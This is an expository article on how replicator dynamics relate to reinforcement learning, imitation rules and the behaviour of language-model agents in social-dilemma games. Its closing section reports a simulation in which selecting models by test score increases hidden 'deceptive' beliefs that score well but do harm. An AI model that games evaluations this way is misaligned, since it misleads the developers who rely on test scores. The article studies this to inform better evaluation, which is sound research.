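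dπ(i)/dt = π(i)[u(i) − ū].

In biology a very large population averages out the luck. Here a very large number of small steps does it.

Dividing the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by 5 puts them between 0 and 1. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time, against a partner that does the same, then earns an average of 0.54 from cooperating and 0.92 from defecting. Its overall average is 0.578, so its probability of cooperating changes at the rate 0.9 × (0.54 − 0.578) = −0.0342. This is one fifth of the −0.171 that the replicator equation gave for a population with 90% cooperators, because the payoffs were divided by 5. Bloembergen and colleagues also simulated pairs of Cross learners with α set to 0.001 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a coin game called Matching Pennies. The learners' paths matched the curves that the equation predicts.

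Two learners, however, are two populations, and neither plays against itself. Each has its own replicator equation, in which the payoffs depend on the other's policy. This can change the outcome. In the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury of −6, a single population settles at two thirds hawks. If two learners who always face each other start near that point, and one plays hawk slightly more often than two thirds, dove has the higher payoff for the other. The other then shifts towards dove, which makes hawk more advantageous for the first, until one plays hawk and the other plays dove.

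### Exploration acts like mutation

Most learners don't adjust their probabilities directly. They keep a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which makes the probability of action i proportional to e raised to the power s(i), its score. If x(i) is that probability, differentiating the softmax function gives

dx(i)/dt = x(i)[ds(i)/dt − the average of ds/dt over all actions, weighted by x].

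So an action gains probability when its score rises faster than average. If each score is the running total of the action's payoffs, ds(i)/dt equals u(i), and the formula becomes the replicator equation. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) uses this form and describes a variant in which older payoffs count for less over time.

Q-learning, a well-known algorithm in reinforcement learning (training by reward), has such fading built in. In a game whose situation never changes, the learner keeps an estimate Q(i) of each action's reward and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward r, so that Q(i) becomes Q(i) + α(r − Q(i)). In the version called Boltzmann Q-learning, the score is Q(i)/τ, where τ is called the temperature. The learner picks almost at random when the temperature is high, and nearly always picks the action with the best estimate when it is low.

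Suppose all the estimates move at their average rate, α(u(i) − Q(i)). Putting this into the softmax formula gives one term with the payoffs and another with the estimates. The estimates can then be eliminated, because softmax makes Q(i)/τ equal to log x(i) plus a constant that is the same for every action and so cancels. The result, which Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived in 2003, is

dx(i)/dt = (α/τ) x(i)[u(i) − ū] − α x(i)[log x(i) − Σ x(k) log x(k)].

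The first term is the replicator equation, running at speed α/τ. The second compares the logarithm of the action's own probability with the average logarithm over the policy. That average is minus the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the actions. The logarithm of a rare action's probability is a large negative number, so this term makes rare actions more likely and common ones less likely. It resembles mutation because it keeps every action in use, including ones that selection alone would drive out, but it comes from the learner's randomness and fading memory rather than from copying errors. The designer sets its strength with the temperature.

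In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, two learners at a temperature of 1 each settle at cooperating about 23% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, they cooperate less than 1% of the time. The 23% comes entirely from exploration, though an observer might mistake it for some willingness to cooperate.

The derivation assumes that all estimates update at once, but a real Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just picked, so an action with a probability of 1% gets one update every hundred rounds on average. Michael Kaisers and Tuyls corrected for this in 2010 by dividing the size of each update by the action's probability. Bloembergen and colleagues report that the corrected algorithm follows the equation precisely. They also cite two independent proofs that, in games with two players and two actions, it converges near a Nash equilibrium if the temperature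 falls gradually.

### Two learners may never settle

A single Q-learner is guaranteed to find the best policy if it has enough experience, its learning rate falls over time, and the rules of its environment don't change. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses that a learner among other learners meets this last condition only if the others' policies are fixed. When they all learn at once, each changes the problem that the others are solving.

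In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. Let x and y be the two players' probabilities of heads. Heads earns the first player y and tails earns 1 − y, so the advantage of heads is 2y − 1. For the second player it is 1 − 2x. The two replicator equations are

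dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x).

These equations keep the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) constant, because any percentage change in x(1 − x) is offset by an opposite change in y(1 − y). The learners therefore move around a closed loop. If they start at x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, the second player learns to show tails, because the first is showing heads more often than tails. The first then shifts towards tails to match, the second moves back towards heads, and the cycle continues for ever, with both probabilities swinging between 0.2 and 0.8. Each probability averages one half over a full loop, so the equilibrium describes the pair's average behaviour even though they never settle there.

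Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that two replicator learners can behave chaotically in rock-paper-scissors, meaning that tiny differences in their starting policies grow exponentially. *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (Sato and Crutchfield, 2002) extended the analysis to learners whose memories fade. In one set of runs, the learners had perfect memory, and ties gave one player 0.5 and the other −0.5. With the same game and learning rule, some starting policies led to regular, nearly repeating patterns and others led to chaos.

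Forgetting pulls the learners towards random play, which sometimes steadies them. When the game was nearly zero-sum, they could reach the equilibrium. But with a memory decay rate of 0.01 and a tie still worth 0.5 to the first player, Sato and Crutchfield found a repeating cycle when a tie was worth 0.025 to the second player and chaos when it was worth −0.365. They found chaos for a significant fraction of the tie payoffs they tried. The replicator equation can therefore describe two learners exactly and still be useless for predicting what either will do much later.

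### Policy gradient neglects rare actions

The algorithms behind most large-scale reinforcement learning belong to a family called policy gradient. The learner adjusts its scores in whichever direction raises its average reward fastest. This sounds like the replicator equation, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes that the formulas look alike without being the same. With softmax, the direction of steepest ascent is

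ds(i)/dt = x(i)[u(i) − ū].

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation, but here it governs the score, not the probability. Converting scores to probabilities multiplies by x(i) again. For two actions, *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) gives the speed as 2x²(1 − x)² times the payoff difference times the learning rate. The replicator equation has x(1 − x) in place of 2x²(1 − x)². With the payoff difference and learning rate both set to 1, the speeds compare as follows.

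| Probability of the better action | Replicator equation | Softmax policy gradient | How many times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.0162 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.000196 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.000002 | 500 |

When an action has a probability of 1%, its score grows 100 times more slowly than it would under the replicator equation. If there are only two actions, the other action's score falls at the same rate, so the first action's probability grows about 50 times more slowly. If the remaining 99% is split equally among many equally poor actions, the first action's probability grows close to 100 times more slowly.

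A higher learning rate doesn't remove this handicap, because the size of the handicap changes as the action becomes more common. A better action takes 4.6 units of time to go from 1% to 50% under the replicator equation and 54 under policy gradient. Starting from 0.1%, it takes 6.9 and 506 units, respectively.

Policy gradient at least moves in the same direction as the replicator equation when there are two actions, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the actions have payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, and the learner picks them with probabilities of 1%, 60% and 39%. The average payoff is 1.23. The replicator equation raises the probability of the best action at a rate of 0.0177. Policy gradient lowers it at a rate of about 0.0007, because the score of the second-best action is rising much faster. The probability of the best action starts to rise only once the worst action has lost most of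 its probability.

Some of the theory holds despite these differences. Russell and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Martino Bernasconi and others that evolutionarily stable strategies in symmetric games are also stable under softmax policy gradient. A learner that starts close to such a strategy will therefore approach it under both the replicator equation and softmax policy gradient, though at different speeds.

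### Neural Replicator Dynamics

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), most of them at DeepMind, based an algorithm on this comparison. They began with a version of Matching Pennies in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner also has a third action, which forfeits the round. They measured regret, the amount by which the learner falls short of the best single action in hindsight. The regret of softmax policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while the regret of Hedge, an older algorithm that accumulates payoffs and applies softmax, stayed constant.

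By the time the opponent switches, the policy-gradient learner almost always shows heads. Tails is now the better action, but its score rises slowly because the learner rarely picks it. The score for heads also falls slowly, because the learner's average payoff comes almost entirely from heads and is therefore only slightly higher than the payoff for heads.

Ordinary policy gradient passes the reward signal back through the softmax function, which introduces the factor x(i). Neural Replicator Dynamics removes this factor with a one-line code change that skips the softmax and adds the advantage directly to the score, so that ds(i)/dt = u(i) − ū. The softmax formula then gives the replicator equation exactly, because subtracting the same ū from every score doesn't change the probabilities. Mathematically, the change is a natural gradient at the output, which measures the size of a step by how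 far it moves the probabilities rather than the scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* also uses natural gradient ascent to recover the replicator equation.

Hennes and colleagues tested Neural Replicator Dynamics on rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that changed every 1,000 steps. They also tested it on two small poker games and a bidding game called Goofspiel, where neural networks chose the actions and the rewards switched sign twice during training. They measured how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In all three of the neural network games, this figure fell faster and ended lower with Neural Replicator Dynamics than with policy gradient. The games were tiny by today's standards (the largest had 2,124 distinct situations), and policy gradient was the only algorithm it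 was compared with. But the experiments show that the extra factor hurts performance in practice when the opponent or the payoffs change.

### Large steps and sampled rewards

The proof for Cross learning fails without small steps. Suppose the learner that cooperates 90% of the time uses the full step (α = 1). If it defects against a cooperator, it receives the maximum reward of 1, and its probability of cooperating falls by 0.9 × 1, to zero. It can then never cooperate again, whereas under the replicator equation a share may approach zero but cannot reach it in finite time. With α = 0.001, the same round would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.8991.

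Large steps also keep learners from following closed loops around the equilibrium in Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors. Each straight step along the curved path lands slightly outside it, so the learners spiral outward.

Small steps are hard to combine with realistic information. The equations for softmax learners above use u(i), the average payoff of each action, but a learner normally sees only the reward of the action it took. REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm, needs only this reward. After each episode, it raises the scores of the actions it took in proportion to the rewards that followed, which gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that is correct on average. According to *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024), a family of replicator-like learning rules converges under similar conditions whether the learners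 know the exact gradient or estimate it with REINFORCE.

Neural Replicator Dynamics suffers more from noise than softmax policy gradient, the algorithm it was meant to improve. A learner that picks an action with 1% probability tries it about once in a hundred rounds, so it must multiply what it learns in that round by a hundred to be right on average. Softmax policy gradient also multiplies the update by the action's 1% probability, which slows learning about rare actions but cancels the factor of a hundred. Neural Replicator Dynamics removes the 1% and leaves the factor of a hundred in place, so a rare action's score moves in occasional large jumps. A designer therefore has to trade slow reactions to rare actions against erratic ones. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identified this difference in noise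 and proposed a compromise that limits the correction for rare actions.

### Changing situations and shared networks

In a game such as poker, a player faces many situations, and an action's reward depends on what the player does later. A replicator equation for one situation must therefore include the learner's policy in all the situations that may follow. Daniel Hennes and others derived such linked equations in 2009 for games with a limited number of situations. When Bloembergen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2015, they found no equations for games with both changing situations and a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles.

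In 2019, Hennes and colleagues proved a limit on a learner's regret in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. They assumed that the learner keeps a separate set of scores for every situation it can distinguish, and weights each update by the probability that chance and the other player's choices lead to that situation. Its regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of updates, so its average regret shrinks to zero. If both players learn this way, their average policies approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires the separate scores, which can be stored in a table for a game like Leduc poker, one of their test games, with 936 situations, but not for every possible conversation.

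A neural network computes the scores for all situations from one set of weights. When training makes an action more likely in one situation, it also changes the probabilities in others, including some where the action has a low payoff. The replicator equation does not account for this side effect. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the system to track the network's internal representation alongside the action probabilities. It proves that a learner settled on a single action keeps the same kind of stability, provided the representation is itself at a well-defined optimum. This result covers only small disturbances near a resting point and does little to explain how a network gets there.

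In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) measured how far neural networks stray from the replicator equation even in games where the situation never changes. They trained pairs of learners on the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, the Stag Hunt and Chicken (a relative of Hawk-Dove). With small learning rates, simple Q-learning and policy gradient roughly followed the paths the equation predicts. Deep Q-networks, in which a neural network estimates the rewards, followed them less closely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these networks mostly ended near mutual defection, as the equation predicts, but a few starting points led elsewhere. In Matching Pennies, their cycles grew wider over time.

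They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent, which is positive when nearby paths separate exponentially. It was about zero in every game except Matching Pennies, where it was 0.039. This is weak evidence of chaos, because the estimate comes from noisy runs and they measured the dimension of the motion as 1.15, close to the 1 of a simple loop. The learners stopped cycling in Matching Pennies when their random exploration fell to zero by the end of training, and cycled again when a little exploration remained. Under the replicator equation alone, the same game cycles forever.

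### Learners that anticipate each other

All the rules so far respond to what the other player does now. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a learner in 2017 that also anticipates how the other will change. They called the method Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. Write v₁ and v₂ for the two players' average payoffs, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of their policies. An ordinary policy-gradient learner climbs the gradient of v₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA climbs the gradient of

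v₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇v₂),

where η∇v₂ is the step that the other player would take next if it were an ordinary learner. In the Stag Hunt, a LOLA learner takes into account that hunting stag more often now will push its partner towards stag, from which it will benefit in the next round. The replicator equation cannot represent this, because its payoffs depend only on the present state of the population.

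*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) simulated 200,000 such learners, whose behavior in large numbers was previously unknown. Each agent had its own softmax policy, and the starting policies were scattered around random play. At every step, the program paired the agents at random, computed the exact gradient for each pair, and let every agent take one learning step.

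| Game | Ordinary policy-gradient learners | LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | All hunt hare | All hunt stag |
| Hawk-Dove | Mostly near-certain hawks and near-certain doves, in equilibrium proportions | The same, but the average takes longer to settle |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Three equal groups, each with a favourite move | Every agent mixes the three moves evenly |

In the Stag Hunt, the outcome also depends on how much the stag is worth. Bouteiller and colleagues mixed LOLA learners with ordinary learners in this game and found that enough LOLA learners could lead the ordinary ones towards hunting stag.

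The population result in Hawk-Dove could not have been guessed from two players. Two LOLA learners come to play hawk 70% of the time because each wrongly expects the other to back down, and both do worse than at the equilibrium. In the population, the average behavior did not show this mistake. When LOLA and ordinary learners were mixed, each type made up about half of the hawks and half of the doves, so the population did not split into LOLA hawks and ordinary doves.

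The three groups in rock-paper-scissors form because agents get stuck on one move. Once an agent almost always plays rock, for example, softmax policy gradient barely raises the score of its other moves. A few agents keep switching to whichever move beats the largest group, so the groups take turns being the largest. This variety comes from a peculiarity of the learning rule, although it resembles the coexistence of species.

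The LOLA learners in this experiment used their partner's exact policy and payoffs, which competitors in a real market would have to estimate. The games also lasted a single round, so no agent could reward or punish a partner for past behaviour. It remains an open question whether anticipation helps cooperation in more complex settings.

### A population of learners has a spread as well as an average

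In these populations, learning shifts probability between actions within each agent, and the agents also differ from each other. A single replicator equation cannot describe both. As with hawks and doves, an average of 50% cooperation may mean that every agent cooperates with probability one half, or that half the agents always cooperate and the rest never do. Agents in the first case can learn, but those in the second cannot because they never try the alternative.

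For Cross learners with two actions, the difference is easy to calculate. If m is the average probability of cooperating, v is its variance across the population, and g is the advantage of cooperating, then

dm/dt = [m(1 − m) − v] g.

When all agents have the same policy, v is zero and the average follows the replicator equation. When every agent is fixed on one action, v equals m(1 − m) and nothing changes. Hu, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games*, replaced the average with a single equation for the whole distribution of policies. The equation's predictions matched simulations of Cross learning, Q-learning and a gradient method, even with only 1,000 agents. Their derivation requires every agent to use the same learning rule with the same settings. The mixed populations of Bouteiller and colleagues would not meet this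 requirement.

Russell and colleagues added chance to this account, in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperating partner is worth b and defecting gains an extra c. If partners stay together only when both have cooperated, the advantage of cooperating over a two-round episode is b times the variance of the population's policies, minus 2c. The variance matters because keeping a good partner helps only if others are worse, so it gains nothing in a uniform population. Policies are numbers between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most a quarter, and cooperating has an advantage only if b is more than 8c (the paper states a weaker bound of 4c).

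They then simulated 1,000 policy-gradient agents with b at 3 and c at 0.1. When all agents started with the same even chance of cooperating, the noise-free equation predicted a move towards defection, but raising the learning rate alone produced a lasting cluster of cooperators. With larger learning steps, chance had more effect on each agent, so the agents' behaviour diverged, and this variety made cooperation advantageous. The learning rate can therefore determine where a population ends up when agents learn from sampled rewards, whereas it changed only the speed in the experiment of Bouteiller and colleagues, where every agent computed exact gradients.

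### Which kinds of training the equation covers

The replicator equation describes a learner that plays the same game repeatedly, has a short list of actions, keeps a separate score or probability for each, and updates it in small steps. Under these conditions, Cross learning, Hedge and Neural Replicator Dynamics follow the equation itself, and frequency-adjusted Q-learning follows it with the entropy term added. A pricing program that chooses among ten prices each morning nearly fits this description, provided demand and the other sellers' situation otherwise stay the same. For softmax policy gradient, the equation can indicate where a learner may settle, but it doesn't predict how fast the learner gets there and doesn't always predict which way it moves first.

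Language models get most of their abilities from learning to predict text. No action earns a payoff at that stage, so there is no game for the equation to describe. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, often with a policy gradient method, which uses rewards to make some outputs more likely. But the model faces a new situation at almost every word because the preceding text has changed, one network handles all these situations, and the rewards are sampled. No theorem connects this process as a whole to the replicator equation. Developers can still use the analogy to decide what to look for. For example, if a model hardly ever admits that it doesn't know an answer, even a large reward for doing so may have little effect at first, because the model will rarely do it during training.

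Even this analogy no longer holds once a company deploys the model with fixed weights. The learning rate is zero, so the model's probabilities for a given prompt stay the same whatever payoffs its answers receive. In a repeated game, the model may still behave differently in the tenth round because the prompt now contains the first nine, and it may shift towards actions that have received high payoffs. But this shift need not be proportional to payoff, and a new instance without the record starts where the last one did. Researchers cannot assume that a particular model's responses follow the equation, but they could measure whether they do.

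A company might also train its next version on records of past conversations. Learning then resumes, but in large, delayed steps that the replicator equation describes poorly. Between such updates, a population of deployed models changes only if people or programs replace some instances, prompts or models with others. Payoffs then affect the population only by influencing what those people or programs select to copy.

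## Turning payoffs into fitness

A payoff becomes fitness only when some process copies successful agents. Suppose one company's sales agent earns 5 a day and a second company's earns 3. If neither company looks at the other's results, both agents keep their shares of the population whatever they earn. If the second company notices the difference and adopts the first company's system prompt, the more successful agent has been copied. How fast the prompt spreads among many companies depends on how often they compare results and how readily they switch when they find a gap, and neither rate is in the payoff table.

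In a learning program, the update rule supplies both. For agents with fixed weights, researchers have to add a copying rule, and the rule they choose affects what evolves.

### The Fermi rule

A common choice is the Fermi rule, the S-shaped curve that Willis and colleagues used for simulated users who imitate each other's assistants. An agent picks a random peer, compares payoffs, and copies the peer with probability

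1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own. The number β is the selection intensity, which sets how strongly a difference in payoff changes the chance of being copied.

The formula comes from physics, where it describes how particles fill energy levels at a given temperature. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* adopts it for evolving populations because changing β alone can move the model from random copying to strict imitation of higher earners. When β is zero, an agent copies any peer half the time, regardless of payoffs. When β is very large, it always copies a peer who earned more than it did and never one who earned less.

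With β at 1, an agent has a 62% chance of copying a peer who earned 0.5 more than it did, and a 38% chance of copying one who earned 0.5 less. Multiplying every payoff in the game by ten widens the gap to 5 and changes these probabilities to 99% and 1%.

*Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that under the Fermi rule, adding the same amount to every payoff changes nothing, while multiplying every payoff by λ has the same effect as multiplying β by λ. A value of β therefore means little without the unit of payoff. Willis and colleagues set β to 1 and rescaled each agent's total payoff to lie between 0 and 1, so their users' chance of copying always stayed between 27% and 73%. With payoffs between 0 and 40, the same β would make the outcome of many comparisons nearly certain.

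*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that the rule has simple exact solutions at every selection intensity, whereas the Moran process has them only when selection is weak. This is a good reason for theorists to use the rule, but it isn't evidence that users or companies follow it.

### Larger payoffs can change the direction of evolution

In the replicator equation, multiplying all payoffs by ten makes every share change ten times as fast along the same path. The Fermi rule gives a different result, even in a population so large that luck averages out. With two strategies, the speed at which the better one spreads depends on the chance of copying upwards minus the chance of copying downwards. In the example above, this difference rises from 24.5 to 98.7 percentage points when the payoffs grow, so the better strategy spreads only about four times as fast. It can't spread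 much faster than that, because the difference can't exceed 100 percentage points.

When β times the payoff gap is small, the curve is almost straight and the population closely follows the replicator equation. At higher values, the population no longer follows the equation closely, and *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* notes that this distinguishes the Fermi rule from the other copying rules it examines. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) places the straight line and the Fermi curve in a wider family, in which the chance of copying never falls as the peer's advantage grows.

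With three strategies, scaling up all payoffs can make a shrinking strategy grow under the Fermi rule. Suppose the strategies always earn 10, 2 and 1, and have shares of 20%, 40% and 40%. The middle strategy earns less than the average payoff of 3.2, so it shrinks under the replicator equation at any payoff scale. Under the Fermi rule with β at 1, it also shrinks, because it loses slightly more members to the top strategy than it gains from the bottom one. If all payoffs are ten times larger, it grows under the Fermi rule, because nearly every comparison ends with the lower earner copying the higher earner. Only the ranking then matters, and the middle strategy outranks 40% of the population while only 20% outrank it.

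### What language models do when the payoffs grow

Classical game theory predicts that multiplying the payoffs will not change a player's choices, because the best move stays the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, first released in January 2026, tests this prediction on language models and compares their behaviour with that of a population that evolves by the Fermi rule. An earlier paper, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), used the same method on three older models, including GPT-4o.

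In the later version of the study, with data from August and September 2026, five commercial models played the Prisoner's Dilemma for ten rounds against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers prompted each agent to minimise. They multiplied these penalties by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, varied the language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic), and told each agent in one line that it was cooperative or selfish. This came to 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

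For comparison, they calculated what would happen in a population of 100 imitators with β at 0.1. Each imitator used one of four rules: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat (repeat the partner's last move) or Win-Stay-Lose-Shift (keep the same move after a good result and change it after a bad one). Players made the wrong move 5% of the time. At the original payoff scale, an imitator copies a peer whose payoff is 10 higher with a probability of 73%. Rescaling the payoffs changes that probability to 50.2% at the smallest scale and almost 100% at a scale of 100. Selection therefore has almost no effect at the small end, where the four rules are about equally common in the long run, while at the large end it leads to defectors taking over the population.

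To compare the language models with this population, the researchers classified each agent's ten moves by the rule they most resembled.

| | Cooperation, scale 0.01 | Cooperation, scale 1,000 | Resembles always defect, scale 0.01 | Resembles always defect, scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 40.1% | 43.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 65.3% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 68.2% | 13.2% | 19.0% |
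| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.1% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% | 8.8% |
| Five models pooled | 47.7% | 60.2% | 43.6% | 28.3% |
| Imitating population | – | – | 26.7% | 100% |

Play resembling constant defection became less common across the pooled models as the scale factor rose, but GPT and Grok account for this decline. In the other three models it became slightly more common, as it did among the imitators. Most of the pooled decline occurred at small scale factors. The defecting share had fallen to 26.6% at a scale factor of 0.25 and stayed between 26% and 31% at larger ones. The classification is rough because most games fit no textbook rule exactly, but a simpler measure, the share of agents that never cooperated in ten rounds, also fell, from 21.3% to 8.9%.

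For most models, the payoff scale affected cooperation from round one, before any agent had earned anything, so the effect could not have come from larger rewards for cooperating. Grok's rate of cooperation on its first move varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales. The numbers themselves seem to change how a model reads the task. The researchers list several possible reasons, including that models rarely see penalties below 1 in a game and that they split decimals into different pieces of text. The effect also varied with the language of the prompt. In English, Grok cooperated 14% of the time at the smallest scale and always at the largest, while Qwen in French varied by only eight points. Wording may explain part of this variation, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties but told the agent to maximise a reward.

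The researchers warn that they compare fixed agents with selection among rules, so the results neither refute the evolutionary calculation nor suggest that selection would favour cooperation. If users did copy the assistants that earned most, larger payoffs could make a model cooperate more but also make its users switch sooner to a defector.

At the experiment's two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. Claude and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, while Qwen and Grok never did. This matters for anyone who treats a system prompt as an inherited unit, because a "cooperative" prompt that succeeds in one game may produce the opposite behaviour when copied into a game with different units.

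### Do agents adapt to the stakes?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) changed a number that should matter, unlike the one changed in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment. Six players each start with 40 units, and in each of ten rounds they put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all savings with probability p.

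Each player expects to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes, and keeps 20 for certain if everyone contributes an equal share of 20. These payoffs are equal when the risk p is ½, so the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk is lower and exactly the target when it is higher.

Four of the five models tested contributed about the same amount at every positive risk, close to the equal share, while Grok 4.20 contributed far more. At zero risk, only GPT-5.6 Luna stopped contributing. Human groups in the original version of the game, by contrast, reached the target in half their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. Removing the prompt's hints about an equal split did not lower any model's contribution. Telling the models that only their own final cash mattered changed what most of them did at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and the full share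 at high risk.

| Average contribution per player | Ordinary prompt, no risk | Own cash only, no risk | Own cash only, 10% risk | Own cash only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
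| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A strong dislike of risk could explain why an agent contributes its share when the risk is 10%, but not why it contributes when the risk is zero. Not knowing which plan earns more doesn't fully explain this either. When the researchers asked in separate calls which of two plans earned more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions stayed the same.

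The agents reacted to what happened during a game, since each saw every past contribution. Claude and Gemini stopped contributing once the pool had reached the target or could no longer reach it. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when its partners always gave the maximum. Grok often kept contributing to a pool that was already full. Qwen usually gave 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, whether or not the pool still needed it, so its groups almost always missed the target by a single round's contributions. In 1,000 games against scripted partners, the models played perfectly in only 186, and in all of those the perfect play was the equal share they tended to give anyway. "Without adaptation" is therefore accurate for how the agents responded to the stakes, but too strong for how they responded to their partners. Some of the wasted contributions may also be arithmetic errors, because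 the prompt didn't show the running total.

Selection is easier to model when an agent follows a fixed habit, because its payoff against each mix of partners stays roughly stable. Huynh and colleagues had every pair of models play together in different proportions, measured what each earned, and put those payoffs into the Fermi rule with β set to 1 per unit of payoff. They calculated selection from the results of real games but did not actually replace one model with another.

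Within a group, an agent that contributes less always has a higher expected payoff than one that contributes more, unless catastrophe is certain. Suppose one agent keeps 22 units and its neighbour keeps 20. If the group reaches the target, the neighbour copies the first agent with a probability of 88%. If the group misses the target and faces a 90% risk of losing everything, their expected payoffs fall to 2.2 and 2.0. The probability then falls to 55%, which still favours the agent that contributed less, even if its shortfall caused the group to miss the target.

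When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen because it paid least relative to its companions. At a risk of 90%, the groups that selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if a model had been picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in changing groups, selection still favoured Qwen at low risk but favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Both results held under stronger selection but not under weak selection, and they changed when the researchers removed one of the competing models, so the measured payoffs alone do not determine which model wins.

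### When the payoff is a test score

Developers often use test scores to choose which model to build on, so a score can act as fitness even if no game is played. The danger is that a model's score can differ from its real value. Eicher studied this problem in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (April 2026) by simulating abstract models.

Each simulated model holds a fixed number of "beliefs", which stand for anything that influences its behaviour. Every belief has an alignment signal, which is how well it does on the test, and a true value, which is how much good or harm it does in use. A belief is called deceptive if it scores well but does harm, though no intention to deceive is involved. The test activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average of their alignment signals, regardless of their true values.

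Models reproduce in proportion to exp(β × fitness). With only two models, this is exactly the Fermi rule. When β is 15, a model with fitness 0.1 higher than another's has about 4.5 times as many offspring on average. A child inherits all its parent's beliefs, and in some versions mutation then replaces a few of them.

The correlation between signal and value, ρ, mattered most. When signal and value are uncorrelated, a quarter of all beliefs start out deceptive, because half score well and half of those do harm. Selection then removes beliefs that score badly, so the deceptive share rises, to about 35% on average in Eicher's runs. Testing can therefore make hidden harmful beliefs more common without creating any. With a perfect correlation, no deceptive beliefs were left.

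In the basic version, where copying was exact, selection intensity had little effect on the final share of deceptive models. It stayed between 19% and 21% at every β, because selection could only sort the models that already existed, and a higher β just sorted them sooner. Mutation added new models, so strong selection had more effect. At a β of 15, the average test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But even with mutation, stronger selection did not raise the average true value, which was slightly negative at a β of 1 and slightly lower at 15.

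In another version, beliefs came from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. Eicher calls it troubling that drawing only 10% of beliefs from the deceptive cluster led to a final deceptive share of 32%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 32% counts every belief that scores well and does harm, including some from the neutral cluster.

Eicher also tried improving the tests. Aiming questions at common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value. Evaluators that became better at detecting harm reduced the deceptive share by about four percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both changes with mutation reduced the deceptive share by nearly nine points and raised true value. Eicher concludes that this combination also significantly increased fitness, but the paper's results show no detectable change (p = 0.554). Eicher didn't test the changes in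 pairs, so it's unclear whether all three are needed.

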